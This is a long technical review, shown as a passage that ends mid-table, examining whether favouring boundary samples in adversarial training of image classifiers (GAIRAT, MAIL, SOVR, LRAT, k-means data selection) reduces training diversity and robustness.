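Photographs aren't spread evenly along the decision boundary. If many tabbies look like terriers, a ranking by margin will list dozens of similar tabbies before it reaches a rarer confusion, such as a curled-up cat that looks like a frog. Each tabby has a small margin, but after the first few, another one adds little information.

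Redundancy can reduce the effective sample size more than the weights do. If every pair among *n* equally weighted samples has a correlation of ρ, the effective number is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 100 boundary samples and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 9.

The correlation in this example is invented, and the mechanism is supported only by argument. There is also some evidence against it. When Liu, Huang and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by difficulty, the hardest images in each class were much more varied than the easiest. Hard images aren't the same as boundary samples, but this result is a good reason not to assume that boundary samples are all alike.

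### Missing subgroups

A class can contain several kinds of image, and some may be far from every other class. Suppose a training set has 900 cats, split equally among tabbies, white cats and hairless cats. Only the tabbies border another class, the dogs. The margins, measured as distances in arbitrary units, are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for tabbies, from 2 to 3 for white cats and from 4 to 5 for hairless cats.

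| Selection | Tabbies | White cats | Hairless cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 smallest margins | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 smallest margins | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| 600 smallest margins | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| 300 at random | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |

Selecting the third of the cat class with the smallest margins leaves out every white or hairless cat. Hairless cats start to appear only after two-thirds of the class has been selected. The smaller selection gives the model plenty of information about the boundary between cats and dogs but none about what most cats look like.

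The white and hairless cats are far from the boundary of a model that has already trained on such cats, but this doesn't mean a new network can be trained without them. A network trained only on the tabbies might classify the hairless cats as dogs. RAST-AT can't correct a mistake like this later because it selects its images only once, using a preliminary model.

Methods that recompute their weights during training have some protection against this narrowing. If the boundary moves towards the hairless cats, their margins shrink and their weights go up again. Mild weights also leave every group some influence. If each tabby has a weight of 10 and every other cat a weight of 1, the white and hairless cats each keep about 8% of the total. GAIRAT's steeper weights would leave them almost no influence until an attack could make the model misclassify them.

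The effective sample size in the mild case is 424 out of 900, but this figure does not show that two of the three groups have lost most of their influence. The example shows how boundary selection could miss subgroups, but it uses a made-up arrangement, and real classes may be less neatly arranged.

### Skew towards confusable classes

Weighting can also change the balance between classes. Suppose a dataset has ten classes of 1,000 images each, and 40% of the cat and dog images lie near the boundary, compared with 5% of the images in every other class. If each boundary sample has a weight of 10 and every other image a weight of 1, the cat and dog classes' share of the total weight rises from 20% to 44%.

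A skew like this is likely on CIFAR-10. Cats overlap with dogs more than with ships in GAIRAT's plot of output scores, and the team in Seoul found that the hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes, mainly animals. Both findings are about the images, not the weight each class receives in training. The skew may be partly desirable. If most successful attacks make the network mistake cats for dogs, boundary weighting is meant to provide extra training on those two classes. The skew becomes a problem if the network gets worse at the other eight.

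Some skew can come from the scale of the distance measure alone. Wang and colleagues, who developed MAIL, point out that the average distance to the boundary might be 10 in one class and 100 in another. Ranking all images by distance would then fill the favoured set with images from the first class, even if they were no easier to attack. MAIL reduces this problem by using a probability margin, which always lies between −1 and 1.

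### A boundary that moves

The boundary shifts throughout training, so the weights change too. Wang and colleagues warn that weights based on a poorly trained network could mislead training, and that the errors could build up. An image that wrongly gets a high weight pulls the boundary towards a bad position, and the next set of weights depends on that position. Both GAIRAT and MAIL therefore need a burn-in period.

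*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports fewer attackable images as training progresses, so the favoured group shrinks after the burn-in. If a batch of 128 has 60 attackable images early on and 15 near the end, its effective sample size under GAIRAT drops from about 60 to about 15. GAIRAT therefore concentrates training on the fewest images in the late epochs, when robust overfitting usually sets in.

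The favoured group also depends on the attack. Gao and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images separately by vulnerability to PGD and to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 10,000 most vulnerable images differed between the two attacks, and in their plots the images on which the rankings disagree clearly outnumber those on which they agree. Step counts are also noisy. Wang and colleagues found that images needing seven PGD steps had much the same probability margins as images needing nine.

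These results show that the choice of favoured images is unstable, but not that this instability reduces diversity. It could even increase diversity, since a group that keeps changing covers more images over a whole run than a fixed one.

### What happens to the images with low weights

The most direct evidence of narrowing comes from Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. For each attacked CIFAR-10 training image, they measured the logit margin, which is how far the correct class's logit exceeds the highest logit among the other classes. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives the classes before turning them into probabilities.

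After plain adversarial training, the distribution of margins had two peaks, one near zero for the difficult images and one at larger values for the easy images. After training with weighting methods such as GAIRAT and MAIL, it had only one sharp peak, near zero. The weighting had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones.

A smaller logit margin needn't mean a weaker defence, because all of a network's scores might simply be smaller. Kanai and colleagues therefore compare the margin with how quickly the scores can change. They call an image potentially misclassified if

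$$z_{k^*}(x)-z_y(x) > -\,(L_{\hat k}+L_y)\,\varepsilon$$

Here *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct class and *z*ₖ* is the highest score among the other classes. Each *L* is a limit on how fast a score can change with the input. If an attack within the budget can close the gap by at most 2.5, an image is safe when the correct class leads by 3, but the attack might succeed when it leads by 2. These limits are hard to compute for a deep network, so the team estimated them from the gradient at each image. By this estimate, most of the weighting methods left more images potentially misclassified than plain adversarial training did.

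The team also analysed a simple model in which an image's scores can move freely. With *K* classes, a constant weight *w* and a long training time *t*, ordinary cross-entropy loss produces a logit margin of about

$$\log\big(Kwt+1-(K-1)\log(K-1)\big)$$

Because of the logarithm, multiplying the weight by ten adds only about 2.3 to the margin. In the GAIRAT batch, each cat-like image has 4.6 times as much weight as it would under equal weighting, which adds about 1.5. Each ship-like image has almost 5,000 times less weight, which could reduce its margin by up to 8.5, or to zero if the margin was smaller than that. Images in a real network share the same parameters, so these numbers won't apply there, but they illustrate how weighting can lower the margins of easy images far more than it raises those of difficult ones.

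Kanai and colleagues don't conclude that training should stop favouring difficult images. Their own method, SOVR, keeps the ordinary loss for most images. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, it gives the 40% with the smallest margins in each batch a different loss:

$$\ell_{\text{OVR}}=-z_y+\sum_k\log\left(1+e^{z_k}\right)$$

This one-vs-the-rest loss penalises a high score for each wrong class separately. In the simple model, it eventually doubles the logit margin, whatever the weights. In a CIFAR-10 run that used it for every image, the margin was 1.87 times as large as with cross-entropy.

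The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly under AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Plain adversarial training | GAIRAT | MAIL | SOVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 | 49.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 51.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 53.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.6 | 37.6 | 41.2 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.7 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 24.3 |

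SOVR did better than plain training in all four cases. It also did better than applying the new loss to every image, which increased overfitting, so part of the benefit came from focusing on images with small margins. The advantage remained when the team added a million generated images (60.9% against 59.3%). Training can therefore give some attention to images near the boundary and still achieve good robustness if the easy images keep their full loss.

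SOVR's weighting is also mild. For random scores, the new loss is about four times as large as cross-entropy, and SOVR multiplies it by 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The images it favours therefore start with about 1.6 times the loss of the others, far below GAIRAT's factor of 22,000.

How much damage weighting does is less certain than whether it does any. MAIL is 8.4 points behind plain training on ResNet-18 in this table, but was only 0.7 points behind in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Differences in training settings probably matter a lot.

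### AugMax's feature plot

In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) studied combining hard and varied training images. They altered CIFAR-10 photographs from three classes in several ways and plotted how a network represented them in its second-to-last layer.

The unaltered photographs formed three clusters with large empty regions between them. AugMix, which applies and blends random distortions, made each cluster broader but put very few images near the class boundaries. The images attacked with PGD collapsed into a small region around those boundaries. Haotao Wang and colleagues conclude that PGD produces hard samples but loses diversity.

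The plot doesn't test boundary weighting. PGD attacked all the photographs in it, regardless of their distance from a boundary, and nobody selected or weighted them by margin. The network had also received only ordinary training. Paiton and colleagues found that such a network has a boundary very close to nearly every image, so PGD can easily push them all across. An adversarially trained network resists the attack, and its attacked images would probably be less crowded together.

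The photographs themselves also stay almost as different from one another as before, since the attack changes each colour value only slightly, but the network's representations of them become much more alike. The paper gives no numerical measure of diversity for the plot, so the plot mainly illustrates how an attack can give varied photographs similar representations in a network that has never trained on attacked images.

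### The logit-scaling test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) independently tested GAIRAT with a version of PGD that multiplies the network's logits by a constant. This leaves the predictions the same but changes the probabilities, and therefore the gradient that PGD follows.

GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from 53.76% under ordinary 20-step PGD to 43.89% when the attack multiplied the logits by 10. With the same change, the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. An attacker would use whichever version works better, so the fair comparison uses each model's lower accuracy, which is 43.89% for GAIRAT and 46.73% for plain training.

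(The two results under ordinary PGD come from earlier papers and refer to networks at the end of training, so they are lower than the best-checkpoint results of 57.8% and 52.0%. Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT for their test, which may account for a little of the drop.)

Multiplying the scores can help an attack. Suppose a network gives a cat image a score of 1.0 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and 0.5 for each of the other eight classes. PGD raises the wrong classes' scores in proportion to their probabilities. "Dog" has a probability of 13%, while the other eight have 72% between them, so most of the gradient pushes towards classes that are unlikely to overtake "cat". After the scores are multiplied by 10, "dog" has 26% and the other eight only 4% between them, so the attack concentrates on "dog", the easiest class to reach.

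This fits the small logit margins that Kanai and colleagues found. They also cite earlier work attributing GAIRAT's weakness to its very uncertain predictions. Plain adversarial training leaves many images with larger margins. Multiplying those margins by 10 pushes the probabilities close to 0 and 1, which can make the gradient vanish, as Croce and Hein showed.

The test is good evidence of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients, which MAIL's developers had suspected. PGD had overstated GAIRAT's robustness. AutoAttack results support this. In the comparisons by Wang, Kanai, Gao and their colleagues, GAIRAT scored at least ten points below plain adversarial training under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

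But gradient masking depends on the shape of the network's scores, which is a separate matter from diversity. A network trained on very varied images can have masking, and one trained on a narrow set could still have gradients that guide PGD well. Once the attack gets around the masking, GAIRAT is about 2.8 points worse than plain training in this test. Narrower learning could explain that difference, but so could the high weights that GAIRAT gives to misclassified and mislabelled images.

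To test for narrowing, researchers would need to run a strong attack separately on different kinds of image, including kinds that got little weight in training. In the cat example, they would compare robust accuracy on hairless cats between models trained with and without weighting. The margins that Kanai and colleagues measured come closest to such a test, but they are for training images and are grouped by difficulty rather than by subgroup.

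### The response from GAIRAT's authors

The code repository for *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* includes an invitation for other researchers to attack its models but no discussion of the logit-scaling test. It also shows that GAIRAT's 0.1-point lead under AutoAttack, in the comparison with extra data, was measured with a budget of 0.031. The other recipe was tested with a slightly larger budget of 8/255, so even this lead may not be real.

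Some of the authors responded indirectly in later papers, including the one on MAIL. Two of them, Gang Niu and Bo Han, also worked on *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, which goes further and argues that training shouldn't skip an image just because one attack fails on it.

### Local reweighting and unseen attacks

Gao and colleagues argue that an image is only ever safe from a particular attack. GAIRAT reduces the weight of images that PGD can't flip, and some of these are vulnerable to attacks that training didn't include. Their alternative, LRAT, creates a PGD version and a Carlini–Wagner version of every image and gives each version a weight of

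$$\omega = 2\sqrt{1-V}$$

*V* is the probability of the correct class in the PGD version, and that probability minus the highest probability of a wrong class in the Carlini–Wagner version. If an image's two weights add up to less than 0.1, LRAT adds the difference to an extra term for that image, so no image drops out completely.

LRAT's formula still gives vulnerable images more weight, although Gao and colleagues describe the method as reweighting only within each image's set of versions. A PGD version with a 20% probability for the correct class gets a weight of 1.79, and one with 90% gets 0.63. The first weight is less than three times the second, so LRAT is better described as a much gentler form of boundary weighting.

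They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.9 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 48.6 |
| GAIRAT | 81.0 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 32.6 |
| LRAT | 82.8 | 53.0 | 50.5 | 48.6 |

GAIRAT, trained against PGD, did better than plain training under PGD but worse under Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, which it hadn't trained against. The pattern was the same on SVHN, where GAIRAT was seven points ahead of plain training under PGD and nine points behind under AutoAttack. LRAT did no worse than plain training under Carlini–Wagner or AutoAttack, but it had trained against both PGD and Carlini–Wagner. AutoAttack was therefore its only unfamiliar test, and LRAT only matched plain training there.

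The mismatch between attacks can't fully explain GAIRAT's weakness. When Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT against the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of PGD, it still did badly against that attack. They take this to mean that the weight function suits only PGD. The result would also fit the explanation that very uneven weights weaken a network whichever attack it trains against.

They also tested the minimum weight. Without it, LRAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.8%. It rose to 48.6% when the extra term used the unaltered image and to 48.9% when it used the PGD version. This weakly supports the idea that a network needs to keep learning from images that seem safe. The reported error ranges seem to come from repeating the attack on one trained network, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The minimum should also rarely matter, because the published formula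 applies it only to images that the network still classifies correctly under both attacks with more than 99.9% confidence. A gain of about one point from such a small change would be surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

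## What share of the data should lie near the boundary?

Kanai and colleagues' results suggest that a network needs to keep learning from easy images as well as those near the boundary, but they don't show how much of each it needs. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Efficiency of Self-Supervised Adversarial Training through Latent Clustering-Based Selection*, treat the mix as a setting to tune. They fill a fixed share, β, of the extra training data with images near the boundary and draw the rest from elsewhere.

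The best β was 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on SVHN. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a network overfits when too much of its extra data lies near the boundary. These results don't prove that training needs diversity, because β changes several things about the training set besides its diversity.

### Training with unlabelled images

The method is a form of semi-supervised adversarial training, which adds a large pool of unlabelled images to a smaller labelled set. (An earlier version of the paper called it self-supervised.) It starts with an ordinary network, the intermediate model, trained on the labelled images alone. This model predicts a class for every image in the pool, and the prediction becomes the image's pseudo-label. A new network then goes through adversarial training on both sets, minimising

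$$\frac{1}{|S_l|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_l}L_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\frac{1}{\gamma\,|S_u|}\sum_{x\in S_u}L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta,x,f_{\hat\theta}(x)\big)$$

Here *S*ₗ is the labelled set, *S*ᵤ is the pool, *L*_adv is the loss on the attacked version of an image, and *f* is the intermediate model. The constant γ sets the balance between the two sets. With γ = 0.5, the pool has twice as much influence as the labelled set. Both terms are averages, so enlarging the pool spreads its influence over more images without increasing the total.

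For CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues used one pool of 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 comes from, and another of a million images generated by a diffusion model. For SVHN, they added 531,000 extra digits to 73,000 labelled ones.

Extra data of this kind has brought the largest gains in robustness so far, but a network takes longer to learn from it. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked after about 75 epochs without extra images, 100 epochs with a tenth of the external photographs, and 185 epochs with all of them. An epoch means 50,000 images regardless of the size of the training set, so the counts are comparable. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to find a small part of the pool that would work nearly as well as the whole pool.

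### Three ways to rank the pool

Running PGD on every image would show which predictions an attack can change, but this would use much of the computation that selection is meant to save. Ghosh and colleagues instead compared three scores that need less computation, all calculated once from the intermediate model.

Prediction confidence is the simplest score. It ranks first the images whose predicted class has the lowest probability, but these aren't always the closest to the boundary. An image with 50% for "cat" and 49% for "dog" lies almost exactly on the boundary. An image with 45% for "cat" and about 6% for each of the other nine classes is much further from a tie, yet it ranks higher because its confidence is lower. The score therefore shares the Boundary Conditional GAN penalty's flaw of favouring images that don't clearly resemble any class.

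The other two scores use the intermediate model's latent space. K-means clustering divides the images into *k* groups, each around its average position, or centroid. An image's score is the gap between its distances to the two nearest centroids:

$$\Delta d = d_2 - d_1$$

Suppose two centroids lie 8 units apart, one among the cats and the other among the dogs. Image A is 4.0 units from the cat centroid and 5.2 from the dog centroid, so its score is 1.2. Image B is 2.0 units from the cat centroid and 7.0 from the dog centroid, so its score is 5.0. The method treats images with smaller scores as closer to the boundary, so it picks A first.

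A small score can also mean that an image is unusual. If *D* is the distance between the two centroids and *s* is the image's distance from the plane midway between them, then

$$\Delta d = \frac{2Ds}{d_1+d_2}$$

Image B is 2.8 units from the dividing plane. If it were moved 20 units parallel to the plane, away from both centroids, its distances to them would become 20.1 and 21.2. Its score would fall to 1.1, which would put it ahead of A, although it would still be four times as far from the plane as A. K-means selection can therefore favour atypical images as well as those between two classes.

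The third score uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the pool as a mix of bell-shaped clusters with different centres and shapes. The model gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster, and the score is the difference between the two highest probabilities. An image with top probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 scores 0.03. But in a latent space with hundreds of dimensions, these probabilities are usually very close to 0 or 1, so the score may not distinguish well between most images.

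K-means gave the best results, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to its coverage. In their two-dimensional plots, the images selected by confidence are scattered, while those selected with the Gaussian mixture overlap and miss some regions. The images selected with k-means cover more of the boundary. They say k-means finds uncertain images within each cluster, but their published algorithm ranks the whole pool by a single score and has no quota for any cluster or class. Any extra coverage is a by-product, and they don't measure it.

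It is also unclear how much the choice of boundary matters. Ghosh and colleagues replaced their own intermediate model with CLIP, a network trained on images and text from the internet. With 10% of the external photographs, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% using their own intermediate model. CLIP wasn't trained on the ten-way CIFAR-10 task, so k-means may be identifying images that are generally ambiguous or strange rather than images close to one network's decision boundary.

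### How β divides the budget

The selection depends on α, the fraction of the pool to keep, and β, the fraction of the kept images that should come from the top of the ranking. With a million generated images, α = 20% and β = 0.4, the extra training set has 200,000 images, of which 80,000 are near the boundary.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the 120,000 images as farther from the boundary. But according to the pseudocode in their appendix, the method takes the nearest 80,000 images and then draws the 120,000 at random from the remaining 920,000, without favoring images that are especially far away or that differ from each other. Some of the images drawn are therefore still fairly close to the boundary, including about 16,000 of the 120,000 that are next nearest after the first 80,000.

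β = 0.4 is also a milder preference than it sounds. Each of the nearest 80,000 images is certain to enter the training set, and each of the others has a 13% chance, so the method favours boundary images by a factor of 7.7. This is far below GAIRAT's factor of 22,000 and close to the limit of 7.4 in the TRADES version of MAIL, which was the version that improved robustness under AutoAttack. In the SVHN experiment, with α = 10% and β = 0.6, the factor is about 23.

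All 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 training images stay in the training set whatever the value of β, and they were not selected by margin. Even at β = 1, the training data would still include ordinary images of cats and ships throughout training.

### How well the selected images work

A wide ResNet (WRN-28-10) trained with 20% of the external images reached 57.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack when k-means chose the images and 54.2% when they were chosen at random. Training with all the external images gave 58.6%, so k-means selection avoided most of the accuracy loss that came with a random 20%.

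How close this comes to the full result depends on the training schedule. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. In the "stepwise" schedule, the learning rate drops sharply at epochs 75 and 90, and in the "cosine" schedule, it falls gradually until the end of training.

| Extra images | Schedule | Epochs | External photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by k-means | Stepwise | About 100 | 57.8% | 57.2% |
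| All | Stepwise | 100 | 57.6% | 55.9% |
| All | Stepwise | 200 or 400 | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| All | Cosine | 200 or 400 | 59.8% | 59.9% |

The longer runs took 200 epochs with the external photographs and 400 with the generated images, so selection cut training to a half or a quarter of that length. On SVHN with the extra digits, selection cut training from 200 epochs to 75.

But training on the full data can also stop early. After 100 epochs on all the external photographs, accuracy was already 57.6%, practically the same as with selection, so most of the time saved for that pool came from stopping early with a suitable schedule. Selection helped more with the generated images, where accuracy was 1.3 points higher than without it at equal training length. Selection also saves storage, but this would matter more with larger images, since a million images of this size take up only about 3 gigabytes.

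The 58.6% is also a weak benchmark for the full pool, because the stepwise schedule last cuts the learning rate at epoch 90, leaving it at one-hundredth of its original value for more than half of the 200-epoch run. With the cosine schedule, the full pool beat k-means selection by 2.0 points for the external photographs and 2.7 points for the generated images.

After about the same amount of training, the random fifth of the pool gave 54.2% and the full pool 57.6%. Each image in the random subset appeared about five times as often, so the difference fits the earlier finding that new images help more than repeated ones. K-means made up for this difference with a subset of the same size.

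A longer training run might also have made up for the random subset's disadvantage. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2022) reports 58.3% under AutoAttack for the same architecture trained with 200,000 unselected images from a similar diffusion model, higher than the 57.2% Ghosh and colleagues got with 200,000 images chosen from a million. The two teams trained their networks differently, so this doesn't prove that random selection is better, but it does show that the training recipe can matter as much as the choice of images. A fair test would give the random subset the best schedule for its size.

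On SVHN, the advantage over random selection was clearer. Ghosh and colleagues repeated that experiment with the digits' true labels instead of pseudo-labels, so wrong labels can't explain the differences. A random 10% of the extra digits gave a robust accuracy of 82.7% under PGD, while 10% chosen by k-means gave 86.3%, about the same as the whole pool at 86.4%. Just 1% chosen by k-means, or about 5,300 digits, gave 82.9%. But these figures come from PGD alone, and PGD exaggerated the benefits of boundary weighting in GAIRAT.

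A smaller network gained less from data selection. With ResNet-18 and 20% of the external photographs, accuracy under PGD was 53.1% for random selection, 53.3% for confidence, 53.7% for the Gaussian mixture and 54.0% for k-means. The order was the same with 1% and 10% of the pool, which makes chance a less likely explanation for such small gaps. But k-means led random selection by only 0.9 points here, compared with about 3 for the larger network, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the capacity argument behind GAIRAT.

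### The chest X-ray test

Ghosh and colleagues also tried the method on medical images. Their labelled set had 852 chest X-rays, half from patients with COVID-19, and their pool came from another collection of 5,910. With a random 10% of the pool, robust accuracy under PGD peaked at 53%. With 10% chosen by k-means, it peaked at 56% after 36 epochs; with 20% chosen by k-means, at 57% after 47 epochs; and with the whole pool, at 58% after 60 epochs.

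These results provide very little evidence about selection. The test set contained a fifth of the labelled X-rays, or about 170 images, so the three-point lead over random selection is about five X-rays. The sampling error on each figure is nearly four points. None of the networks was much use under attack, since a program that always answers "COVID-19" would score 50% at any attack strength.

### Generating boundary samples directly

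The selection method generated a million images for CIFAR-10, which took about four hours on a single A100 processor, and then discarded 800,000 of them. To avoid this waste, Ghosh and colleagues developed a variant that adjusts the diffusion model to generate images near the boundary directly.

The variant takes an existing diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and trains it for a few more epochs with an extra term in its loss:

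$$L_{\text{tot}} = L_{\text{DDPM}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

*L*_DDPM is the usual loss for learning to remove noise. For *L*_reg, the method adds noise to a real image, uses the diffusion model to remove one step of it, and passes the result to the intermediate model. In the k-means version, the penalty grows with the difference between the distances to the two nearest centroids. These centroids come from the labelled images because no pool exists yet. Many of the inputs are still mostly noise, and the intermediate model was trained only on clean photographs, so the distances it produces for them may mean little.

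The final set is again a mix, with a share β of the images coming from the adjusted generator and the rest from the original. At the same speed, generating 200,000 images should take about 48 minutes instead of four hours, plus the time for the extra training.

Robustness was usually best with 10 to 20 epochs of adjustment and λ between 0.4 and 0.6. With more epochs, the images became harder to recognise and less varied, and the classifier trained on them became less robust. Either the lower image quality or the lower diversity could have reduced robustness, so this result alone doesn't show that diversity helps.

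Ouyang and colleagues guided a diffusion model in the opposite direction, towards images whose classes are easier to tell apart. They analyse the two-cloud model from Ludwig Schmidt's proof about sample size, in which the classes are centred at μ and −μ. They add synthetic samples from clouds of the same width centred at *c*μ and −*c*μ, so a larger *c* puts the samples further from the boundary. They prove that the number of synthetic samples sufficient for a given robust accuracy falls in proportion to 1/*c*. In simulations with few samples, robust accuracy was 46% for *c* = 0.5, 66% for *c* = 1 and 76% for *c* = 1.5.

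The result makes sense for this model. The classifier averages the samples to estimate the direction from one class to the other, and at the same noise level, that direction is easier to estimate from samples that are further apart. These samples are also easier to pseudo-label correctly. But a boundary between classes of photographs is far more complicated than a flat plane, and distant samples may reveal little about its finer shape.

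To apply the idea to images, Ouyang and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which pulls an image's representation towards that of a similar image and pushes it away from those of other images in the batch. On CIFAR-10, they compared guided and unguided generation in six settings, with 50,000 to a million images. Guidance changed AutoAttack accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 points, much less than the roughly 6 to 10 points gained by adding generated images at all.

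The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of distance from the boundary from the effect of variety. Some forms of the contrastive loss push images of the same class apart, which could make the set more varied. In a demonstration with Gaussian data, another form moved the classes further apart but packed each one much more tightly.

### Keeping the other images but not attacking them

Researchers can also vary the share of images they attack and leave the rest of the training set unaltered. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* attacks 25% of each batch. An image's chance of selection is proportional to 1/|*m*|, where *m* is its logit margin. Because of the absolute value, confidently misclassified images are unlikely to be chosen, unlike in GAIRAT. The method also computes an ordinary loss on the unaltered version of every image, including those it attacks.

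On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 40.3% when the method chose images by margin, 30.2% when it chose them at random and 38.0% when it attacked every image. If this holds up, attacking a quarter of the images is enough, provided they are chosen by margin. This is hard to reconcile with *Robust Alignment*, where a weaker attack on boundary samples did no harm, although its boundary group was much narrower and would have left out many of the images attacked here.

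These figures need checking. Gao and colleagues' plain adversarial training reached 51.2% accuracy under PGD with the same architecture, so a baseline of 38.0% suggests poor or incomplete training. The result for random selection is even odder. Attacking only a quarter of the images should have helped clean accuracy, but that run classified 71.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78.7% for the run that attacked them all. The paper also reports no AutoAttack results for these networks. The time needed on CIFAR-10 fell by 22%, from 256 minutes to 199.

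### What β changes besides diversity

If the best value of β lies between 0 and 1, some emphasis on boundary images helped but more did not. The cause is unclear, because lowering β replaces boundary images with a random draw from the rest of the pool, which changes several things at once. The randomly drawn images are further from the boundary on average, probably easier to learn, and cover more of the distribution. Their pseudo-labels are probably more accurate, since the intermediate model makes most of its mistakes on images it finds ambiguous. If the images are generated, the random draw may also contain fewer failed pictures.

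Easiness alone could explain the result. In the Seoul team's pruning experiments, the easiest fifth of CIFAR-10 was far more useful than the hardest fifth, even though easy images tend to look alike. Training a network might therefore require many easy images, whether or not they are varied.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the different best values of β on the two datasets to the amount of extra data, and suggest that a smaller β suits a larger addition. The 200,000 images added to CIFAR-10 are four times as many as its original training set, while the 53,100 digits added to SVHN are fewer than its labelled ones. But the two experiments also used different networks and budgets, and the extra CIFAR-10 images were generated while the extra SVHN digits were real, so these two results can't establish a rule.

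Their other evidence for overfitting is that robust accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as they increased α with β fixed. They suggest that the network overfits to boundary points at intermediate values of α, and that the larger quantity of data corrects this at higher values. Yet with β fixed, the preference for boundary images weakens steadily as α grows. At β = 0.4, the method favours them by a factor of 16 when it keeps 10% of the pool, 7.7 when it keeps 20% and 2.7 when it keeps half, and it has no preference when it keeps everything. If the preference caused the overfitting, the harm should have been greatest at the smallest α.

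An experiment could separate distance from diversity by keeping the same 80,000 boundary images and changing only the other 120,000:

| The other 120,000 images | Mostly far from the boundary | Varied | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the rest of the pool | Yes | Yes | Yes (β = 0.4) |
| Next images in the boundary ranking | No | Not controlled | Yes (β = 1) |
| Similar images from the middle of a few clusters | Yes | No | No |
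| Images near the boundary, chosen to differ from one another | No | Yes | No |

If the similar images from the middle of clusters worked as well as the random draw, distance from the boundary would matter rather than diversity. If the varied boundary images worked as well, diversity would be the more likely explanation. All four sets should have the same class balance and similar pseudo-label accuracy. Each should be tested with AutoAttack over several training runs, and any β should be chosen on images outside the test set. Ghosh and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by robust accuracy and acknowledge that k-means selection needs careful tuning. A random draw has no β to tune, so it had fewer chances to get a high score.

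The missing sets are feasible to build. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, select synthetic images for ordinary training by combining closeness to the boundary with gaps in the real data. For a region of latent space *z*, their rule for the number of samples to add is

$$m\,q^*(z)=\left[\sqrt{\frac{r(z)}{\lambda}}-n\,p(z)\right]_+$$

The value *r* is high where images are near the boundary, uncertain and realistic, and *np* is the number of real samples already in the region. The constant λ keeps the total within budget, and the plus sign turns negative results into zero. Suppose λ = 1. A region with *r* = 400 and 15 real samples gets √400 − 15 = 5 new ones. A region with *r* = 100 and 2 real samples gets √100 − 2 = 8. The second region has a lower *r* but receives more images because it has fewer real samples. A further step discourages near-duplicates.

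Moturu and colleagues compared their method with others, including random selection and selection by uncertainty alone, using the same number of synthetic samples for each. The β experiments lack this kind of comparison. In distinguishing handwritten 3s from 8s, their method was 95.4% accurate, compared with 94.9% for random selection and 93.9% for training without synthetic images. Results varied by more than a point between runs, so the lead over random selection is only weak evidence that their method is better. None of these tests involved an attack.

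Researchers can also hold closeness to the boundary fixed while choosing for coverage. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) selected 50,000 generated images, 5,000 per class, from about 103,000 candidates to match the coverage and diversity of the real photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. It also set quotas for prediction margin and uncertainty to keep the mixture of easy and ambiguous images realistic. With the same quotas and a pool of a million images, researchers could build a varied set and a repetitive one with equal margins, then use each for adversarial training.

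## Does a small training subset need a separate measure of diversity?

The share β adds variety only indirectly, because part of the training set is drawn at random. Other methods reward variety directly, using the distances between the chosen images, their range of difficulty or how often training has already used them. With ordinary training, preserving the subset's coverage of the data helps when the subset is about 30% of the data or less, although some ways of doing this make results worse. No experiment seems to show that a separate measure of diversity makes an adversarially trained network more robust at any subset size.

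### k-centre selection

The most direct way to choose a spread-out subset is k-centre selection, which picks *k* images to minimise the largest distance between any image and its nearest pick. Finding the best set is impractical for a large collection, so Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese, who applied the idea to deep networks in 2018, used a greedy algorithm. It starts from one or more images and repeatedly adds the image farthest from its nearest pick.

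Suppose five images lie in a plane beside a straight decision boundary. In the table, the first coordinate is an image's position along the boundary and the second is its distance from the boundary. The last three columns give the distance from each image to the nearest picked image.

| Image | Coordinates | After picking A | After adding E | After adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
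| B | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | (5, 2) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
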